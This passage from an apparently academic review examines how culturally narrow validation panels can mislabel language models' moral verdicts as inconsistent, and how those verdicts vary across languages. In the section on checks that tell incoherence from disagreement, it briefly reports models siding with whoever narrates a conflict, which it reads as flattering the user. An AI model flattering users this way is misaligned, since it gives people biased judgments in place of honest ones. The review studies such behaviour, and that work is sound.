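The share of variation in a broad moral measure that lies between countries can't show how much they disagree about one contested feature. Countries might be equally harsh on average but respond to kinship in opposite ways. To measure that disagreement, researchers have to estimate the feature's effect in each country, as Barrett and colleagues did for intention.

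Small differences between countries can also add up across many questions. *Machine Learning Culture* describes computer models that guessed whether a person came from the United States or one other country, and were right 95.5% of the time on average. Such accuracy is possible even if country explains little of the variation in answers to each question. If two countries split 60–40 and 40–60 on each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, a guess based on one answer is right 60% of the time, but a guess based on all 100 is right about 98% of the time. People in different countries can therefore have clearly different outlooks overall, even though each country has many people on both sides of any one question.

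### Translation and response style

These figures can be compared only if people in different countries answered the same question. Researchers often check a survey's translation with back-translation, in which one translator puts the survey into the new language, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. For the study of 39 societies, bilingual collaborators then checked both translations.

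Back-translation catches mistakes, but it can miss differences in what a word suggests. In some languages, the everyday word for "brother" also covers cousins. A translator would still translate it back as "brother", so the wallet case would pass the check even though readers might imagine a cousin.

People also use rating scales differently. Some tend to agree with statements regardless of what they say, which psychologists call *acquiescence*, and others prefer the ends of the scale or avoid them. Mixing statements with opposite meanings helps correct for acquiescence. Someone who agrees both that people around them can easily choose their friends and that they can't is probably agreeing regardless of content. Milfont and colleagues used such a scale and estimated the general tendency to agree separately from relational mobility.

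Muthukrishna and colleagues merged extreme answers with milder ones, such as "very important" with "rather important", so that a country would not look different only because its people prefer strong language. This preserves the direction of people's views but also hides real differences in their strength. If most people in two countries think kinship matters, but those in one country think it matters far more, the merged answers will make the countries look alike.

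### Three levels of measurement equivalence

Psychologists can test statistically whether a questionnaire works in the same way in different countries. A simple model of one answer is

answer = intercept + loading × concern + error

Here "concern" is what the item is supposed to measure, such as how much someone cares about purity. The *loading* is how strongly the answer depends on that concern, and the *intercept* is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on it. Researchers usually test for equivalence at three levels, and each level requires the ones above it.

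| Level | What must match across countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | The same items belong together | Whether people distinguish the same concerns |
| Same loadings (metric) | A given increase in concern raises the answer by the same amount | How concerns relate to other things, such as religiosity |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | People with equal concern give the same answer on average | Average scores |

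One item on a recent questionnaire asks whether "the human body should be treated like a temple". In a country where religious leaders often use this phrase, people may agree with it out of familiarity. Suppose that people in countries A, B and C all have a concern for purity of 4, and that the item works as follows (with invented numbers):

- A: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3
- B: 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4
- C: 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

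People in country B look more concerned about purity than people in country A only because B has a higher intercept, meaning that people there agree with the statement more at the same level of concern. The loading is lower in country C, so answers there depend less on concern about purity, perhaps because people read the statement as advice about diet and exercise. If the statement grouped with questions about health in another country, the factor structure would differ too.

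Paired cases avoid part of this problem. Suppose a person considers an act wrong to degree *a* in one version and *b* in the other, and that the intercept and loading are the same for both versions. The difference between the two ratings is

(intercept + loading × *a*) − (intercept + loading × *b*) = loading × (*a* − *b*)

Researchers can compare the size of a feature's effect between countries if the loadings match, even if the intercepts don't, because the intercept cancels out when they subtract one version's rating from the other's. This doesn't work if ratings reach the end of the scale, as they could in the study of distant wrongs. It also fails if people can only answer yes or no, since almost everyone in a very harsh country may condemn both versions.

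### Tests of moral questionnaires

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has had mixed results in tests of whether it works the same way across cultures. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 20-item version did not pass an equivalence test across 27 countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a more favourable result for the short version in 30 societies. It found the questionnaire's five concerns in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, but the loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to its concern, differed. On that evidence, people in both groups of countries distinguish the same concerns, but their average scores are not comparable.

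The problem also arises in Western samples. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students and did not find the five separate concerns. Other moral surveys have had similar trouble. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reports that answers from health professionals in California, France and China shared only the basic structure. Possible reasons include wording, a desire to give respectable answers, and the survey format, since the Californians all answered online while some of the others used paper.

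Atari and colleagues developed a new version of the questionnaire that splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they deserve). They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. The six concerns appeared across the countries, and nearly all the loadings matched. Intercepts are rarely exactly equal across so many countries, so they used a method that allows a few mismatches. By convention, scores count as comparable if no more than 25% of the intercepts differ.

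| Concern | Intercepts out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Purity clearly fails the test for equivalence across countries, and loyalty only just passes. The item about the body as a temple was the least equivalent of the purity items. Even with all the countries pooled, it was more closely related to respect for authority (a loading of 0.37) than to purity (0.21).

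Purity is one of the areas where communities seem most likely to disagree about what is morally relevant. The earlier finding that people in Asia score higher on purity is weaker than it looks because, as Atari and colleagues point out, those participants had found an American academic website and answered in English. The differences between East and West were also small enough that differences within each, such as those between men and women or between the political left and right, could be larger.

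The new questionnaire also has sampling problems. It was available only online, and the published table lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan survey. Unless that is a misprint, the Moroccan sample was very unusual, since most Moroccans speak Arabic or Berber.

### Do philosophical intuitions differ between groups?

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this kind of evidence. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of European and East Asian descent gave different answers about whether someone who is right by luck has knowledge. Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. Edouard Machery, Stich and others then found similar judgments about such cases in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States.

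Joshua Knobe thinks philosophical intuitions are usually similar across demographic groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cited 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern of judgments in one group also appeared in another. He argued that there would be little reason to expect such patterns to recur if culture strongly shaped these intuitions.

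Stich and Machery replied in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2022) that Knobe had given a badly misleading picture of the research, and cited many studies that report differences, including some in cultural psychology. Stich had also taken part in the study of intention in ten societies.

Knobe's best-known finding is a good test of his claim. Suppose a company chairman starts a programme to make money, knowing that it will also affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. People tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally if the effect is good. Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat tested this in eight cultures in 2017. The pattern was less general than earlier work had suggested, and it was reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu.

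The two sides are partly counting different things. Knobe asks whether the same pattern appears in different groups, while a study can report a demographic difference even if the pattern differs only in size. The results from trolley dilemmas in 42 countries could support either side, because acceptance fell from one dilemma to the next in the same order everywhere, but by different amounts.

Knobe's evidence also offers only limited reassurance about paired moral tests. He starts from effects that researchers had already found, mostly in Western samples, and checks whether they appear elsewhere. A false inconsistency can arise in the opposite case, when a feature matters to people elsewhere but not to the panel. A Western researcher who had never heard of the rule against widows eating fish would have had no reason to test whether a widow's diet matters morally.

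## How a panel from one culture mislabels model verdicts

Before scoring a changed verdict as an error, test-makers need grounds for thinking that the changed detail doesn't matter. Recent tests rely on the opinions of one or two experts, or of the language model that made the edit, and researchers seldom report where the experts come from. If the people who approve a test all share one culture's view of a feature, a model that coherently follows another view will look inconsistent. But many changed verdicts are errors on anyone's view, and some simple checks can help distinguish them from verdicts that reflect a different moral view.

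### Who decides that a detail is irrelevant

MORPH-1K, a benchmark by Kilov and colleagues, adds distracting material to moral cases. Some of that material is hard to object to, such as the unrelated stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* placed before the case. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also added details to the cases themselves, with instructions to leave the moral content unchanged. The researchers kept an edited case only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words had fallen. They then had the model add features that could matter morally in other circumstances but supposedly not in this one.

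Two experts checked the additions and, after 30 cases, agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues don't give the experts' nationality, though they list the English-only cases and the Western classification of moral concerns among the study's limitations. Thirty cases is also a small sample, so even if the experts had objected to none of them, they might have objected to up to 10% of the full set (the upper 95% confidence limit). Two experts' answers also can't show what other people would think, however many cases the two read.

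In one case, Anika Patel's family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its elderly members, and she wants to pay an agency instead. The edited version adds that she works as a nurse. Someone could think that her training means she owes her relatives more care than the others do, or that it makes her a better judge of what they need. How much her training adds to her duties probably depends on what people expect of daughters. The edit also adds a soft sigh from her mother, which a reader could take as a sign of hurt.

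A doubtful label has little effect on the results in MORPH-1K, because the pass mark is low. Models' lists of moral features from before and after the additions had average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69, so every model passed. If a model lists five features for the original case and adds Anika's training as a sixth for the edited one, the five might match at 0.86 and the sixth at 0.61. The average would then fall to 0.82, which still passes easily. A bigger risk is that a model is credited with stability when it has overlooked something that many people care about.

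Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit the Reddit conflicts they studied. For one type of edit, they told it to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, so the model chose which detail was irrelevant. Two reviewers of unreported nationality then read 100 edited conflicts. Both thought the central conflict was intact in all 100, and both gave an overall pass to 94.

The reviewers agreed much less about side effects. One found unintended changes in 19 of the 100 conflicts and the other in 8, and they agreed on 75. Two people marking 19 and 8 conflicts at random would agree on about 76 (0.19 × 0.08 + 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.76). The audit is therefore decent evidence that the edits kept the main conflict, but very weak evidence that they changed nothing else morally relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that their rewrites could alter how intentional an act seems or how close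 the characters are, and that the Reddit data are culturally skewed.

Another type of edit required the model to remove a non-essential sentence. From a conflict about body image, it removed the sentence in which a 21-year-old woman gives her height and weight. At least three of the four models tested then changed their verdict. Anyone who thinks her age or size affects how much a remark about her body hurts would say the edit had changed the case itself.

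Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant details in a cluttered story. GPT-4o rewrote 30 stories, and one moral philosopher, whose nationality was again unreported, chose the best 12. The test didn't use paired cases, but assessors still judged relevance by comparing two answers to each story and saying which had better identified the morally salient features. Of the 586 assessors, 73% lived in the United Kingdom and four lived in India.

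In one of these stories, Chloe "follows the teachings of her local church" and has to decide whether to keep a friend's secret about sleeping with another friend's boyfriend. People could disagree about whether Chloe's faith is morally relevant or an irrelevant detail, and about half of the assessors had no religion. The researchers gave characters names from a range of ethnic backgrounds, as they later did in MORPH-1K, but this didn't make the group of assessors more diverse.

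### Labels from English-speaking countries

Some older datasets came with more information about the people who labelled them. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples by online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In one task, which is directly about relevance, workers described how a character usually treats another person, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. An explanation counted as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. Five other workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed.

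People in different societies may have different ideas of what an everyday reasonable person is like. For a separate task about how pleasant various experiences are, Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly asked workers to take the perspective of a typical person from the US.

Hendrycks and colleagues also checked some of their labels by having English-speaking workers in India relabel short scenarios in which the narrator either did something clearly wrong or didn't. Ten people judged each scenario, and the majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than from cultural differences.

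This is reassuring about obvious wrongs, but the check didn't cover the explanations for unequal treatment, and the scenarios avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. Majority votes also hide disagreement. If each Indian worker had agreed with the original label only 74% of the time, the majority of ten would still have matched it in about 94% of scenarios.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced another widely used dataset, MoralChoice. About 100 annotators labelled it, with three assigned to each question. Ninety per cent lived in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries, including Canada and Australia. Researchers still use its scenarios, and *Consistency Is Not Validity*, for example, used 587 of them as cases with a clear answer. Labels from a mostly American group can therefore stay in use after the original study.

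### How an agreement rule admits disputed features

A validation panel works like a gate. Suppose *n* people each say whether a feature is irrelevant, and the test-maker admits the paired case if at least *k* of them say that it is. If a share *p* of the population calls the feature irrelevant, and the panel members are a random sample who answer independently, the chance of admission is

P(admitted) = Σ C(n, i) × p<sup>i</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − i</sup>

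where the sum runs from i = k to i = n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With 8 of 10 required and *p* = 0.9, the chances that exactly eight, nine or ten people agree are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to 0.93.

| Rule | 90% call it irrelevant | 70% call it irrelevant | 50% call it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
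| 4 of 5 | 92% | 53% | 19% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 80 of 100 | 99.9% | 2% | Almost 0% |

If two experts judge independently and must both agree, they will admit a quarter of the features on which their population is evenly split. The share is probably higher if they trained or work together. Larger panels are much better at keeping out features that their own population disputes.

However, *p* describes only the population that the panel comes from. If 90% of that population calls a feature irrelevant but half of the people in another country think it matters, recruiting 100 people from the first population instead of 10 raises the chance of mistaken admission from 93% to 99.9%.

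### One set of answers, two scores

Suppose 90% of people in Country A call one kind of feature irrelevant, compared with 50% in Country B. A test-maker drafts 100 paired cases. Eighty vary something that everyone in both countries calls irrelevant, such as the colour of a shirt, and the other 20 vary a feature of the disputed kind. The test-maker recruits ten people from Country A and requires eight to agree.

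The panel will admit all 80 undisputed pairs and, on average, 20 × 0.93 = 18.6 disputed ones, for a total of 98.6. Suppose a model treats the disputed features as morally relevant, as half of Country B does. It always gives the same answer to the same text, and its verdict never changes with the colour of a shirt. If its verdict changes in every disputed pair, its inconsistency score is 18.6 / 98.6, or about 19%.

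With a panel from Country B and the same rule, only 20 × 0.055 = 1.1 disputed pairs would get through on average. The same answers would then score 1.1 / 81.1, or about 1%.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With five disputed pairs instead of 20, the score under Country A's panel would be about 5%. A test that changes only the weather may contain almost no disputed pairs, while one that changes kinship, rank or religion could contain many. Also, people who think a feature matters won't always change their verdict because of it. If the disputed features changed the model's verdict in only half of the admitted pairs, the score would be about 9%.

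A different kind of model could also score 19%. If a model ignored every varied feature but gave its usual answer to each text only a little over 89% of the time, its answers to the two versions would differ in about 19% of pairs by chance. Those flips would be scattered across the whole test, whereas the flips of the model that follows Country B would all involve disputed features. Reporting flips separately for each kind of feature would therefore be much more informative than reporting only the total.

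A developer who trained a model to improve its score would reward it for adopting the majority view in Country A. The training might also remove some random flips, but the developer couldn't tell from the score alone how much of the improvement came from fewer random flips and how much from adopting that view.

### A friend's lift and an honest mistake

A case about friendship shows how a test can wrongly label a model inconsistent. A man misses a shift without warning his employer so he can drive someone to a job interview. The passenger is a neighbour he barely knows in one version and his oldest friend in the other. Nine of ten panel members say the passenger's identity is irrelevant because the man lets his employer down either way. The model's verdict is that he acted wrongly when he drove the neighbour but not when he drove the friend, so the test-maker scores the change as an error.

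One reason for the model's answer is that a close friend may have a claim on the man's help strong enough to outweigh a shift, while a near-stranger does not. In the dilemma about the lost train ticket, Indian participants were more willing than Americans to put a friend before a rule. The panel members can still object that the model gives friendship too much weight.

A case about an honest mistake can lead a test to wrongly label a model insensitive. Suppose a farmhand leaves a gate open, and a neighbour's goats wander onto the road and die. In one version he did it out of spite, and in the other he honestly believed the field was empty. The panel has said that an honest mistake must matter, but the model's verdict in both versions is that he should replace the goats, so the test-maker scores this as an error.

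This answer is defensible too. As with strict liability, basing compensation on the outcome spares the neighbours an argument about what the farmhand believed. Many panel members might even agree with the model, because they can blame the farmhand less and still think he owes his neighbour the goats. If the test-maker asked them only whether intent matters, they may have answered about blame rather than compensation. Panel members should therefore answer the same question as the model, about the same case.

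The calculation for the gate also applies here, with *p* as the share of people who say the mistake must matter. A model that follows Country B could lose marks both for responding to friendship and for not responding to the mistake. Making it more or less sensitive to details in general would improve one score and worsen the other.

A model can be at fault even when its verdicts change in a coherent way. Suppose it always judges theft more leniently when the thief belongs to a high caste. If no careful person could accept the reasons for this, the model's fault is that it follows an unjust principle, not that it is inconsistent.

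### Flips that culture cannot explain

If a model's answers include the claim that the passenger's identity makes no difference, but rate the man's action as wrong only when he drives the neighbour, they are inconsistent whatever any panel thinks about friendship. Random changes in the verdict aren't cultural differences either, since nobody believes that missing a shift is wrong on some runs and fine on others.

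Researchers have found many changes in model verdicts that are hard to attribute to culture. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early language model a sentence in which the narrator advises a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". Changing only her name, from Lauren to Ruth, lowered the model's probability that the advice was clearly wrong from 55% to 46%.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked for incoherence in current models without asking a panel for the right answers. They tested nine models as AI agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for a legal review before intervening. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. In the third,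 a customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the agent can either answer or just send a link.

In the main part of the test, the researchers accepted either decision as long as the model made it coherently. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of severity. The price of the upgrade, for example, rose from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A coherent model's decision should stay the same when only the wording changes. As the stakes rise, the decision may change at some point but shouldn't swing back and forth. The model should also lean clearly one way instead of deciding almost at random.

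None of the nine models was coherent across all three scenarios. In the most extreme result, changing only the wording shifted the rate at which a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

This method still depends on the researchers' judgment that the paraphrases preserve everything that matters. A rewording could make a request sound more or less respectful, which some readers would care about. But subtle differences in tone are not a plausible reason for a model to go from almost never doing something to almost always doing it. Three scenarios are too few to show how common such large swings are.

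When a model has to pick between two victims, its choice less clearly contradicts what it says. Like the people Bigman and Gray surveyed, the model may be using gender only to break a tie. The charge of incoherence is stronger in a case like the missed shift, where the model could have given the same verdict twice.

### Checks that tell incoherence from disagreement

Test-makers can run three checks on a flip before deciding what it means. The table shows the expected results for a model that condemned the man for driving the neighbour but not for driving the friend.

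| Check | Random flip | The model contradicts itself | The model disagrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both versions many times | Similar rates of condemnation | Clearly different rates | Clearly different rates |
| Ask separately whether the passenger's identity matters | Any answer | "No" | "Yes", with a reason that also fits new cases |
| Reverse the order of the answers or the roles | Verdict may change | Verdict may change | Same principle in each version |

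Repeated sampling helps show whether a difference between the model's verdicts is due to chance. If the model condemns the man in 95 of 100 runs about the neighbour and 10 of 100 about the friend, chance can't explain the difference. If the numbers are 55 and 48, chance easily can, because the standard error is about 7 percentage points, roughly as large as the difference itself.

The two versions could still differ because of some accident of wording, so it helps to write several paraphrases of each. Libert and colleagues ran every paraphrase 100 times and subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce:

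variation due to wording = variance between paraphrases − p̄(1 − p̄) / n

Here p̄ is the average rate across the paraphrases and *n* is the number of runs per paraphrase. They set negative results to zero. Suppose five paraphrases, each run 100 times, have condemnation rates of 45%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 55%. Their variance is 0.00145, which is less than the 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025 expected from chance, so there is no sign that the wording matters. If the rates are 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the variance is 0.16. Subtracting 0.0025 leaves 0.1575, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. For such an unstable model, a 40-point gap between one text about the neighbour and one about the friend would be poor evidence that friendship made the difference.

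Repeated runs are especially useful in morally ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the less consistently a model answered an unaltered text, the more often its verdict flipped after an edit. Edits changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. People from different cultures probably also disagree most about ambiguous cases, so random flips and defensible differences are likely to occur on the same test cases.

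The test-maker can ask the model whether it matters who the passenger was, and why. It is best to ask in a separate conversation, because asking for the principle first could change the verdict that the principle is supposed to explain. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered texts changed, whereas identical runs disagreed only about 8% of the time.

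In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) automated a similar check. They collected 11 models' answers to paraphrases of 10,000 moral questions, generated a short rule of thumb for each answer, and measured how similar the rules were in meaning. The highest score for any model was 0.681, where 1 would mean complete consistency. They also used an automatic score to select the paraphrases, so they would still need to show that each paraphrase left the moral question unchanged.

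Comparing rules is useful for paired cases because one rule can support two different verdicts. The rule "A duty to a close friend can outweigh a duty to an employer" fits both of the model's answers about the missed shift. Tests that compare only positions would miss this. *VAL-Bench* (2025), for example, had annotators in the United States judge whether two responses on a controversial issue agreed. The annotation guidelines counted two people who condemn the same thing for different reasons as agreeing. That is sensible for a test of positions, but it can't show whether both responses follow from the same principle.

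A model may also make up a principle to fit a verdict it has already given, which is how van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret the explanations in their study. A better test is whether the principle predicts the model's answers to new cases. If friendship excuses the missed shift, the model should probably also excuse the man for missing a committee meeting to help the same friend. It should be less likely to excuse him if the friend could easily have taken a bus.

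Test-makers can swap the order of the answers, putting "not wrong" before "wrong". If the verdict changes, the model was probably responding to the position of the answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, swapping two options changed a small Google model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios. After the researchers trained the model to produce better moral arguments, the figure fell to 6.6%.

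But the training didn't improve the model's moral judgment. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Giving the original model four worked examples reduced the flips further, to 2.1%, but the model then called 32 of the 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a model judges well, though failing it is good evidence of a problem.

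Test-makers can also reverse the roles, so that the friend misses a shift to drive the man. If the model excuses the man because friendship can outweigh work, it should excuse the friend too. Test-makers can also tell the story from the other person's side. The same Google model sided with the narrator, whoever was telling the story, in 45.3% of everyday conflicts before training and 44.0% afterwards. If a model forgives the man only when he is the one asking for advice, it is probably flattering the user, and friendship doesn't explain its verdict well.

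A model can pass all three checks and still give a verdict that the panel rejects. To find out whether that verdict is defensible, test-makers need to hear the reasons of people who agree with it, and panels from several cultures are more likely to include such people.

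## Whether models' verdict differences follow human cultural differences

When a model excuses a woman for borrowing from her brother but not from a stranger, its answer may match what people in some society would say, or it may match nobody's view. Tests produce false inconsistencies in practice only if people could defend some of these changes in verdict, and a change that follows a real population's judgments is a good candidate. Researchers have mostly looked for such patterns by asking models the same questions in several languages. Verdicts change with the language, but there is little sign that they move towards the views of its speakers.

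### Three patterns

The table shows the effect of kinship on verdicts in two invented populations, each with its own language, and in three possible models. In the first population, the same share of people condemn the woman whether the wallet belongs to a stranger or to her brother. In the second, the share is 50 percentage points lower when the wallet belongs to her brother.

| | First language | Second language |
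|---|---|---|
| People who speak the language | 0 | −50 |
| Model with the same verdicts in every language | −20 | −20 |
| Model that follows the speakers | −5 | −45 |
| Model that changes with the language but follows no population | −30 | +10 |

Researchers can identify the model whose verdicts stay the same by asking each model in both languages. To tell the other two apart, they also need judgments on the same cases from speakers of each language. If a model follows the speakers, its verdicts in each language should be closer to the judgments of that language's speakers than to anyone else's. Testing this requires more than two languages, because a random change in verdicts between two languages has an even chance of going in the same direction as the difference between their speakers. Researchers also need to repeat the runs. They need to ask some questions about the plot as well, since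 a model that misunderstands Hindi will give odd verdicts in Hindi whatever its moral views.

As with the trolley dilemmas, how harshly a model judges overall is separate from how much weight it gives a particular feature. Most multilingual studies compare verdicts on whole cases, so they can show that a model is more lenient in one language, but they don't measure how much kinship affects its verdicts.

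Multilingual studies can show whether differences between verdicts have a cultural source, but a flip can be defensible without one. Even the model whose verdicts are the same in every language could be wrongly judged inconsistent if the panel came from the first population.

### Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages

Some early comparisons between models and people around the world used the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Takemoto, in which larger models broadly shared the average human preferences but exaggerated them, choosing almost deterministically. Where people spare the younger group about three times in four, such a model might do so nearly every time.

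In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 107 languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models. For each language, they calculated how often a model spared humans, larger groups, women, the young, the fit and people of higher status. They measured the Euclidean distance between these six rates and the human rates. This distance can range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

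Only three models had an overall distance from people below 0.6. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points on each of the six attributes (0.6 / √6 ≈ 0.245). GPT-4o mini was the furthest from people, largely because it made the same kind of choice almost every time.

These gaps are large compared with the differences between countries. In the Moral Machine data, the AMCE for age varies by little more than 0.2 across countries, or about 10 percentage points in how often people spare the young. For species, the range is about 20 points. The distance therefore depends mainly on how extreme a model's preferences are, and is a poor measure of whether the model follows a particular country. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest model overall, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English. Showing that its Chinese answers were distinctively Chinese would require finding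 that they were closer to those of people in China than to those of people elsewhere.

When Jin and colleagues clustered languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one cluster, and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur into another. The model's preferences changed with the language, but these clusters don't obviously follow cultural differences among speakers. English and Chinese were grouped together even though people in the United States and East Asia differ noticeably on age and status.

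These early studies forced models to choose between victims, and Jin and colleagues had to match languages to countries using rough population figures. Later researchers used everyday conflicts, collected judgments in each language, and separated the effect of a prompt's language from the effect of the country it mentions.

### Judgments from speakers of six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

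The human judgments came from four datasets. English speakers labeled ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, and Chinese annotators labeled CMoralEval. The researchers machine-translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, contains judgments collected separately from speakers of each of the six languages, so it needed no translation.

Farid and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and decide whether an action was permissible. They scored agreement with the human labels using weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model for always giving the same answer.

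| Source of the judgments | Result |
|---|---|
| English speakers | English scored best on every part |
| Chinese annotators | Russian scored best (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind |
| Speakers of each language | English 0.75, Spanish 0.63, Chinese 0.62, Russian 0.57, Arabic 0.47, Hindi 0.32 |

Models' answers in English usually matched human judgments best, even when the judgments came from speakers of other languages, and answers in Chinese matched the Chinese data no better than answers in other languages did. If models picked up a community's moral views along with its language, we would expect Hindi answers to match Hindi speakers about as well as English answers match English speakers.

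But a low score can have other causes. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a model that always says yes gets a weighted F1 of 0.33, and a coin toss gets about 0.50. If UniMoral's questions are roughly balanced, a score of 0.32 suggests the models were barely doing the task in Hindi. The Chinese-origin scores may be little better than guessing in any language, in which case Russian's narrow lead means nothing. Annotators may also have disagreed more in some languages, making the majority answer harder to predict. A better test would be whether a model matches Hindi speakers' answers more closely when it responds to the same dilemmas in Hindi than in English.

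Translation is a problem for the other datasets. *MET* (2026) criticises multilingual tests for translating English dilemmas without adapting their institutions, currencies and customs. A story about an American couple's wedding list is still about Americans when translated into Hindi, so a model that judges it by American customs may have understood it correctly.

Farid and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer on average, justified its verdicts. They had another model identify the ethical theories behind its explanations. Reasoning about overall consequences was the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. Appeals to divine command made up 3% or less in every language, including Arabic, and the Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the group. An expert checked 40 of these classifications, all in English or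 Hindi, and mostly agreed with them.

UniMoral also compares the models' choices with the annotators' scores on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Concern about care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the concerns the questionnaire measures did. This is weaker evidence than the explanations, because people's questionnaire scores may also be poor predictors of their own choices.

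Changing the language therefore changed the verdicts without making the moral ideas behind them more local. Farid and colleagues searched the public training text of one model, OLMo 2 32B, for passages that shared phrases with its answers. For the Chinese answers, 89% of the matching web pages were in Chinese. Shared phrases don't prove that those pages influenced the verdicts, but the model apparently had local text to draw on and still reasoned in much the same way.

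### Harsher or more lenient in another language

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of a story independently of the language in which a model reasons about it. They gave nine models 847 conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval, using every combination of English and Chinese. On the Reddit conflicts, switching the reasoning language changed the share of verdicts that condemned the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for switching the story language.

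Most models were more lenient in Chinese. For the dilemmas from China, this generally moved their verdicts further from the Chinese labels. About 30% of the models' verdicts were against the narrator, compared with half of the labels. The labels were converted from multiple-choice answers, so their even split is only a rough guide to Chinese opinion.

On the whole, the models seem to have judged more leniently in Chinese while applying much the same priorities. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and authority predicted a harsh verdict in each combination of languages. The rankings of these concerns were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88.

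Verdict differences can look more cultural in individual cases. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model judged the parents wrong in English, on grounds of equality, but sided with them in Chinese, on grounds of loyalty. A careful person could probably defend either verdict. But one striking example is easy to find among nearly 1,900 dilemmas, and nobody asked Chinese and English speakers to judge this one.

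In the most recent study, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on up to 105 short stories in six languages. The same model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, while those of two different models in the same language correlated at 0.81. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference per story was 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models.

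For these stories, the model mattered more than the language. This is fairly close to the first pattern, in which verdicts stay the same everywhere. The correlations are high partly because every model condemns obvious wrongs, and on contested stories they fell to 0.70 and 0.62. Huang and colleagues had no human judgments of the same stories in all six languages, so the remaining differences may or may not match differences among speakers of those languages.

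Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent differences between languages come from how people use the word "yes". If someone asks "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who says *hai* ("yes") usually means "That's right, I don't agree." An English speaker's "yes" could mean that or "I do agree." Recording only the first word of a reply could therefore make a difference in grammar look like a moral disagreement. When the researchers interpreted the opening "yes" or "no" by a fixed rule, it contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions but 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

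### Institutions as a possible source

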